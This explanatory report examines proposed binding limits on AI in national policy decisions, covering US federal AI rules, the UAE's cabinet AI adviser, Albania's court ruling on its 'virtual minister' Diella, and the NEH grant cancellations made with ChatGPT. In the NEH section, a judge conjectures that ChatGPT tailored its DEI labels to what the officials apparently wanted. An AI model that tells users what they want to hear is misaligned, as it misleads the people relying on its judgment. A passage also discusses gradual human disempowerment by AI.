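# Binding Limits on AI Decision-Making in National Policy, and the Institutions That Could Enforce Them

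## What it means for AI to decide national policy, and why limits are proposed

Binding limits on AI decision-making in national policy are legal rules that reserve certain policy decisions for people who must answer for them. Policy decisions set rules, spending or state action for many people at once, such as a regulation, a budget cut or a use of force. Governments have used computers for decades to carry out such decisions, for instance to calculate taxes and pay benefits. Officials can now also hand over part of the work of making them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can summarise evidence, write drafts and compare options. Formal transfers of power remain rare (the best-known case is Albania, whose government gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025). Far more often, an official signs a decision and outsiders cannot tell how much of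 it the official made.

### Degrees of reliance

Suppose a health ministry pays grants to 400 local programmes and must cut the total by a tenth. It relies on AI least when it uses it only for background research. An official asks an AI system to summarise the programmes' evaluations, then works out the cuts herself. The system can still skew the result by leaving out an evaluation, but she can find the omission by checking the files. The ministry relies on AI more when the official chooses the cuts and the system drafts the submission to the minister, including the reasons for them. The ministry's stated reason for a cut may then be one that nobody there held.

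Ranking shifts more of the choice away from the official. The system scores all 400 programmes, and the official cuts the lowest-scoring ones until the savings reach a tenth. Whoever chose the scoring rule has therefore largely decided which programmes close. A rule that counts patients treated per dollar will tend to close rural programmes, while one that counts distance to the nearest hospital will tend to spare them.

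At the next degree, the system names the programmes to close and the minister normally approves the list. This is formally an AI-assisted decision, one that a person takes after an AI system has supplied advice, a ranking or a draft. If the minister approves the list without examining it, her approval is a de facto delegation to the system. At the last degree, no person takes part in the decision. The system stops payment to any programme whose score falls below a threshold, which makes each stopped payment an automated decision.

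A lawyer can usually identify an automated decision from a description of the procedure. De facto delegation is much harder to identify because it depends on what the official did between receiving the list and signing it. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the director of the US Office of Personnel Management, gives agencies an unusually exact test, which is to ask where the justification for a decision actually came from. An AI output can be a "principal basis" for a decision even when a human formally approves the result, and if the official's recorded reasons for rejecting a candidate merely restate the system's, the agency should treat the output as the basis. Kupor wrote this for hiring, but the equivalent question for the minister is whether she could defend each closure on her list from the evaluations, without the system's text in front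 of her. Experiments on human reviewers give some reason to doubt that she could.

### Which decisions and which rules

Refusing one clinic's grant is an individual decision, meaning an official decision about one person or organisation, while abolishing the grant for all clinics is a policy decision. Most existing law on automated decisions covers individual decisions, and gives the person concerned a right to notice, an explanation or an appeal. A budget cut may hurt thousands of people without being a decision about any of them. Some actions involve both kinds of decision. A ministry that carries out a budget cut by closing forty programmes has made one policy decision and forty individual ones, and a rule may cover the individual decisions but not the policy decision behind them.

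The rules also differ in force. A limit is binding if it is a legal rule, someone can establish that it was broken, and the breach carries a consequence. Kupor's memorandum is not binding in this sense because, by its own terms, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The memorandum it interprets, M-25-21, is stricter. Issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, it requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect any of several listed interests: a person's or organisation's rights and access to services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets. The definition doesn't mention budgets or rulemaking, the procedure by which US agencies make regulations. AI used to decide a general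 spending cut would therefore be covered only if the cut significantly affected one of those interests. M-25-21 is also an instruction within the executive branch, so OMB can rewrite it.

Under an older principle of public law, whoever receives a power from the law must exercise it themselves unless the law allows them to pass it on. The legislature chose that person, and parliament and the courts can call them to account. English courts held in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that civil servants may act in a minister's name, because the minister still answers to Parliament for what they do. The courts have also examined whether a minister really made the decision they signed. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the High Court quashed a refusal of permission to dig gravel on farmland because the housing minister had a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister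 objected, and so had let a colleague decide. A minister who approves whatever list an AI system produces seems to be in much the same position, except that the housing minister had published his policy and this minister would not have to disclose hers. American law has a separate doctrine, nondelegation, which concerns how much lawmaking power Congress may give to agencies. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that neither it nor any other prevailing US doctrine is an intrinsic barrier to government use of AI, even where the system replaces human judgment.

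### How far governments have gone

The fullest public record is the US federal inventory that OMB published in April 2026, which lists 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Accounts of the growth differ. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies and a 105% rise from 1,757 uses the year before, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and a 69% rise, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,100. On either count, part of the rise comes from better reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 after it began to include research projects. About half the entries, 1,818, were in deployment or pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies classed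 445 as high-impact, including 215 from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

These figures count tools, so they are weak evidence of who decides policy. Many entries involve low degrees of reliance. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), from the US International Trade Commission, lists first drafts of documents and briefings with Microsoft's Copilot, and other US agencies have begun trying AI for drafting regulations. Two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, are closer to the spending example. FedScoop reports that they identify job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity programmes. Whether that is ranking or de facto delegation depends on what staff do with a flagged grant. The inventory also omits the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies' national-security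 uses. According to Brookings, it also leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that the Trump administration set up in 2025.

The United Arab Emirates has publicly gone further than any inventory entry suggests. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet and all boards of federal entities and government companies as an advisory member from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now lists it as an advisory member of those boards but gives no example of its advice. In April 2026 the government set a larger goal of moving half of its sectors and services within two years to "agentic" AI, which carries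 out a series of steps on its own. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

On 2 September 2026, the UAE cabinet launched a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised assistants. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before ministers and make recommendations from an approved set of sources, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system links new topics to past cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on each. At the same meeting, the cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions "within a governed framework", but WAM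 did not specify which steps the AI performs. The strategy that the cabinet approved on 25 November used softer language. The strategy refers to models "supported by" agentic AI across half of government operations and aims to halve the time that operations and strategy-making take, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

The United Arab Emirates built an AI adviser for its cabinet, and according to the announcements, ministers still formally make the decisions. All of this comes from the government's own statements or press reports of them. None of these sources includes a figure for how often ministers depart from the system's recommendations, which would show whether it only advises or in practice makes the decisions.

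### The arguments for limits

Most arguments for limits start with accountability. Voters can remove a minister, a parliament can question her and a court can demand her reasons, but these checks don't work on an AI system. A minister who signs an AI-generated list of programmes to close is still answerable for it, and ministers were already signing papers they had not read before AI. The difference is that AI can replace the more junior official who would have known why a programme was on the list. That loss supports a duty to record who set the rule for scoring programmes, and why, more than it supports a ban.

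A second worry is scale. A faulty scoring rule can misjudge 400 programmes in the same direction, while an official's mistake on one file affects only that file. Several ministries may also buy the same product (GovExec counts 102 federal uses of Copilot). Coglianese and Lai counter that correcting one shared algorithm may be easier than retraining a large number of officials. That advantage depends on somebody noticing the fault. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in deployment lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. Missing paperwork does not prove that safeguards are missing, but it suggests that faults may go unnoticed.

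Officials may also lose expertise. Those who stop reading evaluations will eventually be unable to tell a good summary from a bad one. This effect would be slow and hard to measure, and governments have long let outside contractors take over work that officials once understood. Still, the current US figures are not reassuring. Brookings found contractors involved in 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies disclosed an origin, and since the start of 2025 the federal government had advertised only 160 full-time posts that explicitly require AI expertise.

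The argument from concentrated power is that whoever writes an AI system's instructions, approves its sources or owns the model influences every decision that passes through it. FedScoop reports that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, suggested AI could go through orders and memoranda to keep agencies in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent". Using a model that follows its instructions removes the resistance that many officials could offer by objecting, delaying or resigning. The objection that an elected president is entitled to obedience, and that officials who stall have no mandate, holds within the president's lawful discretion. It fails where a statute, rather than the president, sets the purpose of the spending, or where nobody outside can see the model's instructions.

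Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make the most far-reaching version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI comes to supply the work and the revenue, governments will need their citizens less and be under less pressure to respond to them. This can happen without any AI system being hostile, through replacements that each make sense on their own, and a loss of human influence in the economy or culture makes the loss in government harder to reverse. How much a state's responsiveness depends on needing its citizens is open to dispute. States that live on oil revenue are often less responsive, which fits the argument, but Norway found oil and remained a democracy, so democratic institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens economically.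 Limits on policy decisions would also address only part of the problem, since requiring ministers to set budgets would not change how much tax revenue comes from AI rather than human work.

### The case against strict limits

The alternative to AI is human government, which has a mixed record. Coglianese and Lai describe its failures: officials tire and have limited memories, they prefer evidence that confirms what they already think, criminal sentences show racial bias, and the outcome of a disability claim varies markedly with the official who handles it. Groups often make these problems worse because members suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. The disasters Coglianese and Lai cite include the Bay of Pigs invasion, the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the US response to the 2020 pandemic. A strict limit on AI preserves human decision-making along with its faults.

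Coglianese and Lai also cite results in AI's favour. One study projected that an algorithm for bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42% with no rise in crime. Another estimated that machine learning could raise the number of water-pollution violators that inspectors find by as much as 600%. AI can also speed up agency work. The Federal Communications Commission used an AI tool to sort 22 million public comments on a single rulemaking, more than any staff could read closely. Coglianese and Lai do not claim that AI would have prevented the disasters, and they accept that a system can learn bias from its data. They argue that an agency should ask whether a given tool does a given task better than the present process.

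That is a sensible standard, but it is much easier to apply to bail than to a budget. The disasters Coglianese and Lai list are mostly policy decisions, while the measured successes are predictions about particular people or factories, where someone can later check whether the defendant reoffended or the plant broke the law. Nobody can check the health ministry's cut this way, because people disagree about what a good cut would be. Coglianese and Lai partly answer this by arguing that machine learning makes government more accountable, because it works only when someone states its goal with mathematical precision. That argument fits the prediction systems they had in mind in 2022, but a language model will accept the instruction "find the least valuable programmes" and supply its own definition of "valuable". Their case is therefore strong against a rule that would keep AI out of research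 and sorting, but much weaker against one that requires a minister to choose the criteria and give her own reasons.

### The government as its own limiter

A government that limits its own use of AI writes the limit, pays for its enforcement and is bound by it, whereas a bank or drug company is regulated from outside. Under M-25-21, each agency judges whether its own use of AI is high-impact. Its chief AI officer, whose duties include promoting AI, may waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", although the agency must report the waiver to OMB and, as far as the law permits, publish a summary. FedScoop found that some agencies removed the high-impact label from uses they had listed around the April 2026 compliance deadline. Brookings identified 32 uses that agencies had downgraded since 2024, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice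 Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Some of these judgments may be correct, but the agencies that made them also benefit from them.

A government's leaders can also give ministers an incentive to let AI act without review. Under the Emirati plan of April 2026, the government assesses ministers partly on how fast they adopt agentic AI, so a minister who insisted on reading the files first would hurt her own assessment. A limit on such a government binds only if someone outside the chain of command, such as a court, a legislature, an independent auditor or another state, can discover a breach and impose consequences for it.

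## Albania's AI minister before the Constitutional Court

Opposition deputies in Albania asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella, an AI system that Prime Minister Edi Rama had presented as his minister for public procurement (the state's buying of goods and services). On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request without deciding whether the decrees were constitutional. In its reasons, however, it treated Diella as a tool rather than a minister, and it stated general principles for any public body that uses AI.

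### From portal assistant to "virtual minister"

Diella went online on 19 January 2025 as the virtual assistant of e-Albania, the state's portal for public services. Fortune (2025) reports that its makers worked with Microsoft and that it helped users navigate the site. By September the government credited it with 972,000 interactions and said that 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. These figures measure help-desk activity, and a seal on a document does not show that Diella decided who should get it.

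Rama gave Diella a larger role that month, at the start of his fourth term. According to the Austrian magazine Kosmo, he promised that it would rid public tenders of corruption entirely and joked that it had no cousins to favour. Anliker, a reporter for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, wrote that its job was to compare bids independently by algorithm. If officials then sign a contract with whichever bidder the system ranks first, that is de facto delegation. Each award is an individual decision, but choosing to send the state's tenders through such a system, and setting the criteria, is a policy decision.

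What Diella has done in tenders is much less clear. According to Radio Nacional (2026), the court described it as an instrument for processing procurement data faster and so preventing unlawful conduct, but that describes its purpose. None of the press reports on the case identifies a tender in which Diella compared the bids or chose the winner, so they give no basis for saying that it decides tenders or has even helped with one.

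The decrees contain little detail about the virtual minister, Diella. Decree no. 331, of 12 September 2025, appointed Rama as prime minister, and its Article 2 made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Decree no. 333, of 15 September, appointed the cabinet and repeated the clause. The new ministers swore their oath with a hand on the Constitution. In the cabinet list published by Albania's Council of Ministers, Diella appears only inside Rama's own entry, as a "virtual Ministry". However, Java News quotes a page on the Council's website that called Diella Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Within two weeks of the announcement, Kayser-Bril concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the system was "not really part of the government".

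Rama used both descriptions in parliament on 18 September. He gave Diella the floor as a minister, but justified this by telling deputies that the decree had placed it among his own responsibilities, so it was speaking in his time, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Opposition deputies banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, Fortune reports.

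### Why the court turned the deputies away

Thirty-nine deputies of the Democratic Party brought the case, more than the one-fifth of parliament required to do so. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the Constitution nor any statute. They also alleged breaches of the separation of powers and of the rules for appointing ministers. Kosmo reports a simpler argument behind these claims, that only real people may hold government office because an algorithm cannot answer to citizens.

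The judges considered the case on the documents alone on 26 May 2026, announced the result on 8 October and gave their full reasons on 9 November. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the October notice. The majority asked whether the request fitted any of three kinds of case that Article 131 of the Constitution allows the court to hear: reviews of normative acts, disputes over powers between state institutions, and questions about whether someone qualifies for a constitutional office.

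The court classed the contested clauses as individual rather than normative because they concern one particular person, the appointed prime minister, and do not lay down general rules. That put them outside this kind of review. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) quotes the court as adding that the clauses were not in themselves an "autonomous and sufficient" legal basis for creating new powers, duties or structures. The deputies lost, but the ruling also constrains the government, since no ministry can now plausibly cite the decrees alone as authority for Diella to award a contract.

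The complaint about the president's powers came closer to succeeding. The court accepted that it could amount to a dispute over powers, and that such a dispute can exist even when the institutions involved deny it. But the deputies lacked standing, the legal right to bring the challenge, because they had not identified any constitutional power of their own that the decrees infringed. According to Radio Nacional, the powers at issue belonged to the prime minister, the Council of Ministers and parliament. Rama benefited from the decrees and his party had a majority in parliament, so the institutions with a better claim to standing had little reason to bring a challenge.

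The opposition does not always lose on such grounds. In the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 18* (2026), the same head of the Democratic Party's parliamentary group and the same lawyer had represented one-fifth of the deputies in a challenge to a parliamentary decision, and they won. Alfa Press' *The Constitutional Court annuls the Assembly's decision* (2026) reports that the court annulled new rules increasing the number of committees, partly because the way parliament had been convened violated deputies' freedom of expression. The deputies in that case could invoke their own rights in the chamber, whereas the court did not recognise any right of theirs that the Diella clauses took away.

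The majority found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to any office, so the rules on who may be a minister did not apply. It described Diella as an AI program that does not represent a natural person, has no legal capacity and therefore holds no rights. It also found that Diella was not a ministry, because it had no organisational structure, assets or separate legal responsibility. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), which draws on the state news agency ATSH, contains these passages.

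This reasoning is nearly circular. The deputies complained that Diella lacked the qualities of a minister, and the court cited that lack as the reason it could not hear the complaint. The court could review the president's appointment of an ineligible human being, but there is apparently no appointment to review if he gives the title to software. The majority can reasonably reply that a title without legal effect leaves nothing to annul. But the government may then keep using the title, along with whatever authority the public attaches to it.

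One judge agreed that the request should fail but objected to how far the majority had gone. According to Radio Nacional's summary of the judge's concurring opinion, the individual character of the clauses was enough to decide the case, and the deputies had not asked the court to rule on a dispute over powers or on eligibility. The judge argued that a court may choose which legal rule applies to a request but may not change what the request is about. The practical danger is *res judicata*, the principle that a question a court has settled cannot be reopened. A later applicant with a better claim might find that the court had already decided it in a case where nobody had argued the point.

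The decision did not confirm the appointment as constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports. 24 Ore's headline is less accurate. It credits the court with finding that the prime minister has the power to create the platform, but the passages quoted in the article contain no such finding, and one of them says that there was no place for examining the merits. In practice the clauses survive, and Diella's role remains in force, as TV Klan (2026) notes.

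### Whether an AI system can hold public office

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have decided the merits and struck the clauses down. They argued that a minister must be a natural person, because the office requires someone who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that calling Diella a minister conflicted with the laws on how the state administration and the Council of Ministers are organised, so it was not merely a political choice or a matter of image.

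An earlier ruling gives them some support. When President Ilir Meta refused in 2019 to appoint Rama's nominee for foreign minister, Gent Cakaj, the court upheld the refusal. It held that the prime minister, parliament and the president share responsibility for appointing ministers, and that an appointment should guarantee the "constitutional qualities" of the office, according to Exit News' *Constitutional Court Upholds President’s Refusal to Appoint Foreign Minister*. If a president must check those qualities in a human nominee, it is odd that he can sign a decree referring to a "virtual minister" without anyone checking them. The majority would presumably answer that Cakaj, unlike Diella, was a candidate for a real office.

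The majority and the dissenters agree that Diella is not a minister, but disagree about what should follow when a government calls it one. Their grounds also differ in how well they would hold up if the law changed. The majority relied heavily on Diella's lack of legal personality, but legislatures can grant legal personality to non-humans. Companies have it, which lets them own property and sign contracts. A parliament that gave it to AI systems would remove much of the basis for the majority's reasoning.

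The dissenters' argument would be harder to overcome through legislation. A human minister can lose her post, her reputation and, if she commits a crime, her freedom, whereas dismissing Diella would deprive it of nothing. The decrees still make Rama answerable for the system, but that makes him the office-holder and Diella something he uses. The majority reached the same conclusion. In the reported opinions, no judge argues that an AI system can hold ministerial office.

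### What the stated principles can bind

The majority declined to rule on the decrees but set out how public bodies may use AI. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the Constitution and statutes give to institutions and officials. Its use needs a clear and foreseeable legal framework, especially where the results may affect people's rights, duties or legal interests. Institutions must ensure human oversight, cybersecurity, data protection and safeguards against discrimination, and they must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. The body or official to whom the law gave the power always remains responsible and cannot use technology as an excuse to avoid that responsibility.

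The court did not annul or order anything, so officials can keep using Diella exactly as before without disobeying the ruling. The court also did not need the principles to reject the request. They would become a binding limit only if a later court applied them to an actual decision and attached a consequence.

A case would most likely arise from a disputed tender. Suppose Diella ranks five bids for a road contract, an official signs the award to the top one, and the company that came second sues. The company has suffered a concrete loss, and it can argue that the contracting authority let a tool make a choice that the law gave to the authority. The principle that a tool cannot replace a legal power would support that argument, and a court that accepted it could set the award aside. The company would still have to prove what the official did before signing, and the agency that runs the system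 would hold much of the evidence.

General policy is a harder case. The principle about public powers is broad enough to cover a minister who lets an AI system set a budget or draft a regulation. But a budget has no losing bidder to challenge it, and the deputies who tried to enforce the constitutional rules on everyone's behalf have just failed for lack of standing. The demand for a clear legal framework is also strongest where particular people's rights and duties are affected, which suggests that it applies more to individual decisions than to general policy.

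The ruling barely addresses de facto delegation. A minister who approves every recommendation unread remains responsible for the result, which formally satisfies the principle on responsibility. The court required human oversight but, in the reasons as reported, set no test for it. Kupor's test for US federal hiring, based on where the justification came from, is more exact. The Albanian ruling would stop a government from claiming that Diella, and not an official, had lawfully decided something, but few governments would need to claim that.

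Albania also lacks an obvious body to oversee such systems. As a candidate for European Union membership, it is not yet bound by EU standards, although its government has promised to align its laws with them, according to DW. For now, the people who run Diella hold the power in practice to suspend it.

### The agency and the actor

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), the agency behind Diella, reports directly to the prime minister. In December 2025, Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime placed its director and her deputy under house arrest. According to the allegations Kosmo reports, the two steered contracts to companies close to them and used threats to drive competitors away, kidnappings took place in connection with this, and the scheme misdirected several million euros. Rama resisted calls to resign and replied that AKSHI had saved citizens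 more than €600 million and over 7,000 years of queuing. Kosmo's account ends in late May 2026, when the investigation was still open and no court had established the allegations.

The case concerns the agency's contracts, and nothing in it shows that anyone tampered with Diella. But it weakens the argument that software is incorruptible because it has no relatives or salary. Whoever sets the criteria for comparing bids can use them to favour a company, and the result would look more neutral than a bribed official's choice. Denisa Kele, who teaches computing at the University of New York in Tirana, warned that an AI minister programmed by people under suspicion could become a well-disguised instrument of abuse.

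Anila Bisha, the actor who supplied Diella's likeness and voice, filed the other lawsuit in the Administrative Court in Tirana against the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a state-owned company called Apel and Rama himself. She says her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant and wants the court to suspend the "minister" until it gives a final judgment, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government's media agency called the suit meaningless but said it welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. Kosmo reports that the contract expired at the end of 2025 and listed the case as pending in late May 2026.

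Bisha does not face the deputies' problem with standing, because the image and voice are her own. But her claim rests on consent and a contract, not on who may exercise a minister's powers. If she wins, the government could still use the same software with a different face and voice.

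## The US humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used ChatGPT to produce reasons for cancelling many of them. Unlike Albania's opposition deputies, the grant-holders had standing to sue because each had lost their own funding. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal district judge in New York, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* traces in unusual detail how ChatGPT's answers became part of the decision to cancel the grants.

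### From executive orders to a prompt

Several people shaped the criterion for cancelling grants. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". A further order in February gave agency heads 30 days to review all their grants in consultation with DOGE. NEH staff rated each award made since President Biden took office as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with the subjects in the January order, but their review did not itself cancel any grants.

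Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or assessed a humanities project before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then went back to the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable", looking for more to cancel. He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters.

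Fox gave ChatGPT only that description, without the application, the expert reviews or a definition of DEI. He admitted that he was unsure how the model understood the term. The president had chosen the subject and Fox had set a very low threshold with the words "at all", but the model supplied the definition of DEI.

ChatGPT applied the definition broadly. It answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws because it would help people understand Roman history, and for digitising old Boston Pops concerts because sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. It also flagged repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It sometimes answered no, as it did for a West Texas programme where veterans and others would discuss war literature, but it answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans. McMahon suggested that the model might have inferred from the repeated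 requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them, but this is conjecture and she cites no test of it in her opinion. The words "at all" are enough to explain much of the result, since nearly every history project relates in some way to a culture or a group of people.

### One film, from description to letter

One of the grants supported a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white militia in Louisiana killed scores of Black people in 1873. The spreadsheet described the massacre as the worst single case of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. ChatGPT classed the film as DEI because it "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox copied such explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", then combined them with the NEH staff ratings to make the final lists. When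 the plaintiffs' lawyers later asked him under oath why the film counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race."

The lists went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. The day before the lists took effect for most grantees, he wrote to Fox that grants whose rationales showed no DEI component should continue, but added that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald testified that he did not think the Colfax film was DEI either, but its grant ended with the others.

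The cancellation letters gave none of these reasons. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It also said that the grant materially failed to comply with its terms, although DOGE had not checked any grantee's compliance. The letters carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff had typed the signature and Fox had sent them from an address outside the NEH. A film-maker could not have learned from the letter that a chatbot had classified the project, or how.

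It is less clear that ChatGPT decided the film's fate. DOGE's cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era grants kept their funding. The officials had marked 1,057 grants as DEI, so roughly 400 were cancelled without that label. A yes from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, as Cavanaugh confirmed, but grants could also be cancelled after a no. McDonald described the aim as a "clean slate" after the Biden years. Most of the grants would therefore probably have been cancelled without AI, and the model mainly supplied reasons for the cut. Under Kupor's test for federal hiring, which depends on where the justification came from, ChatGPT's answer would still be the basis for any cancellation with no other recorded reason.

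### Why the cancellations were unlawful

DOGE had no power to cancel the grants. Congress gave the NEH's funding powers to the agency's chairperson, who must normally wait for advice from a council that includes 26 private citizens before approving or refusing an application. An executive order created DOGE, and the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that its authority was "purely advisory". McDonald testified that he had been the final decider. McMahon did not accept this, because his email contradicted it and he could not explain why some grants had survived while similar ones had not. She found that he had done little more than let DOGE use his name. The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, still attributes the cancellations to McDonald, acting on information from his subordinates.

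Like the English court in the *Lavender* gravel case, McMahon looked beyond the signature to find out who had made the decision. She concluded that Fox and Cavanaugh had, not ChatGPT. In her view, an official who cannot explain a choice has not really made it. That reasoning might also apply to a minister who signs an AI system's list without reading it. But the minister would have been free to reject the list, whereas McDonald objected and was overruled.

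McMahon also ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, and Congress may decline to fund some kinds of activity. But NEH grants pay for the grantees' own speech, and officials had withdrawn awards because they disliked the viewpoint they saw in them. Government lawyers cited Supreme Court cases that upheld funding restrictions. McMahon replied that Congress had set the restrictions in those cases, whereas here it had told the NEH to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture. She found that targeting grants for their association with the Biden administration was a separate violation.

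This reasoning did not depend on ChatGPT's mistakes. An official who cancels a grant for a concert archive because he wrongly believes it promotes DEI is still punishing a viewpoint, so the government would have lost even with a more accurate model. Many of the absurd examples in the opinion are therefore evidence of carelessness more than of illegality.

The content of ChatGPT's answers mattered more for equal protection, which the Fifth Amendment guarantees against the federal government. The government needs a compelling reason to classify people by race or religion, and a strong one to classify them by sex. Fox's search terms named several such groups, and McMahon found hundreds of ChatGPT rationales that rested solely on a project's connection with a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Fox admitted he had done nothing to keep ChatGPT from discriminating by race in what it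 classed as DEI. The government denied that it had used protected characteristics at all.

This seems the most contestable of the three grounds. The labels described a project's subject, and a white historian can hold a grant to study Black history. The court moves from the subject of a grant to the treatment of people with little discussion of the difference. The rulings on free speech and on DOGE's authority do not depend on that step.

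### The defence that ChatGPT did it

The government also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Its lawyers cited Fox's testimony that he had used the model only to show the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon called the model "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and used the answers without meaningful review. Neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which he had disagreed with the model's rationale and spared the grant. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations and blames the chatbot, which does not stop courts from punishing the lawyer.

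Fox had also defended ChatGPT's answers as correct. One was about *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. He testified that ChatGPT had rightly classed it as DEI because it focused on "Jewish cultures" and on women's voices within them. After that testimony, the government could hardly claim that the model had acted against its wishes.

Under the resulting rule, an AI system's classifications become a government's own for constitutional purposes when it adopts them in an official action. Albania's Constitutional Court stated a similar principle about responsibility but ordered nothing, whereas the US principle helped to overturn more than 1,400 decisions. Both principles establish who is responsible for an AI system's output, but not how carefully anyone must read it.

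A harder case would arise if an agency bought a ready-made scoring product whose criteria its officials did not know. The government could then say, with some truth, that it had not chosen the criteria. McMahon's reasoning suggests that it would still be answerable for the scores because it had adopted them. But a discriminatory purpose might be more difficult to prove without a prompt in an official's own words.

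### What an official could still do with AI

The court applied existing rules to a decision made with AI and did not limit the use of AI as such. Neither its declaration nor its injunction mentions AI. The result would have been the same if Fox had read all the descriptions and written the labels himself.

Suppose the chairman had instead asked ChatGPT which grantees had failed to file required financial reports, and had cancelled those grants himself under a valid termination clause. None of the three grounds would have stopped him, even if ChatGPT had misread some of the files, because he would have been the proper official applying a lawful criterion. A grantee who had in fact filed the report would have needed a different legal claim. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future awards, and her injunction leaves the NEH free to act on "lawful and individualized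 grounds". She did not say whether a person must do the individual assessment.

The obvious legal objection is that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, lets courts set aside decisions and regulations that lack a reasoned explanation. The plaintiffs had made this claim, but McMahon left it undecided. They had already won the relief they wanted, and Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether district courts could hear such claims about cancelled grants. The case therefore does not settle whether a chatbot's 120-character reply, based on a short summary, is an adequate reason for ending a grant.

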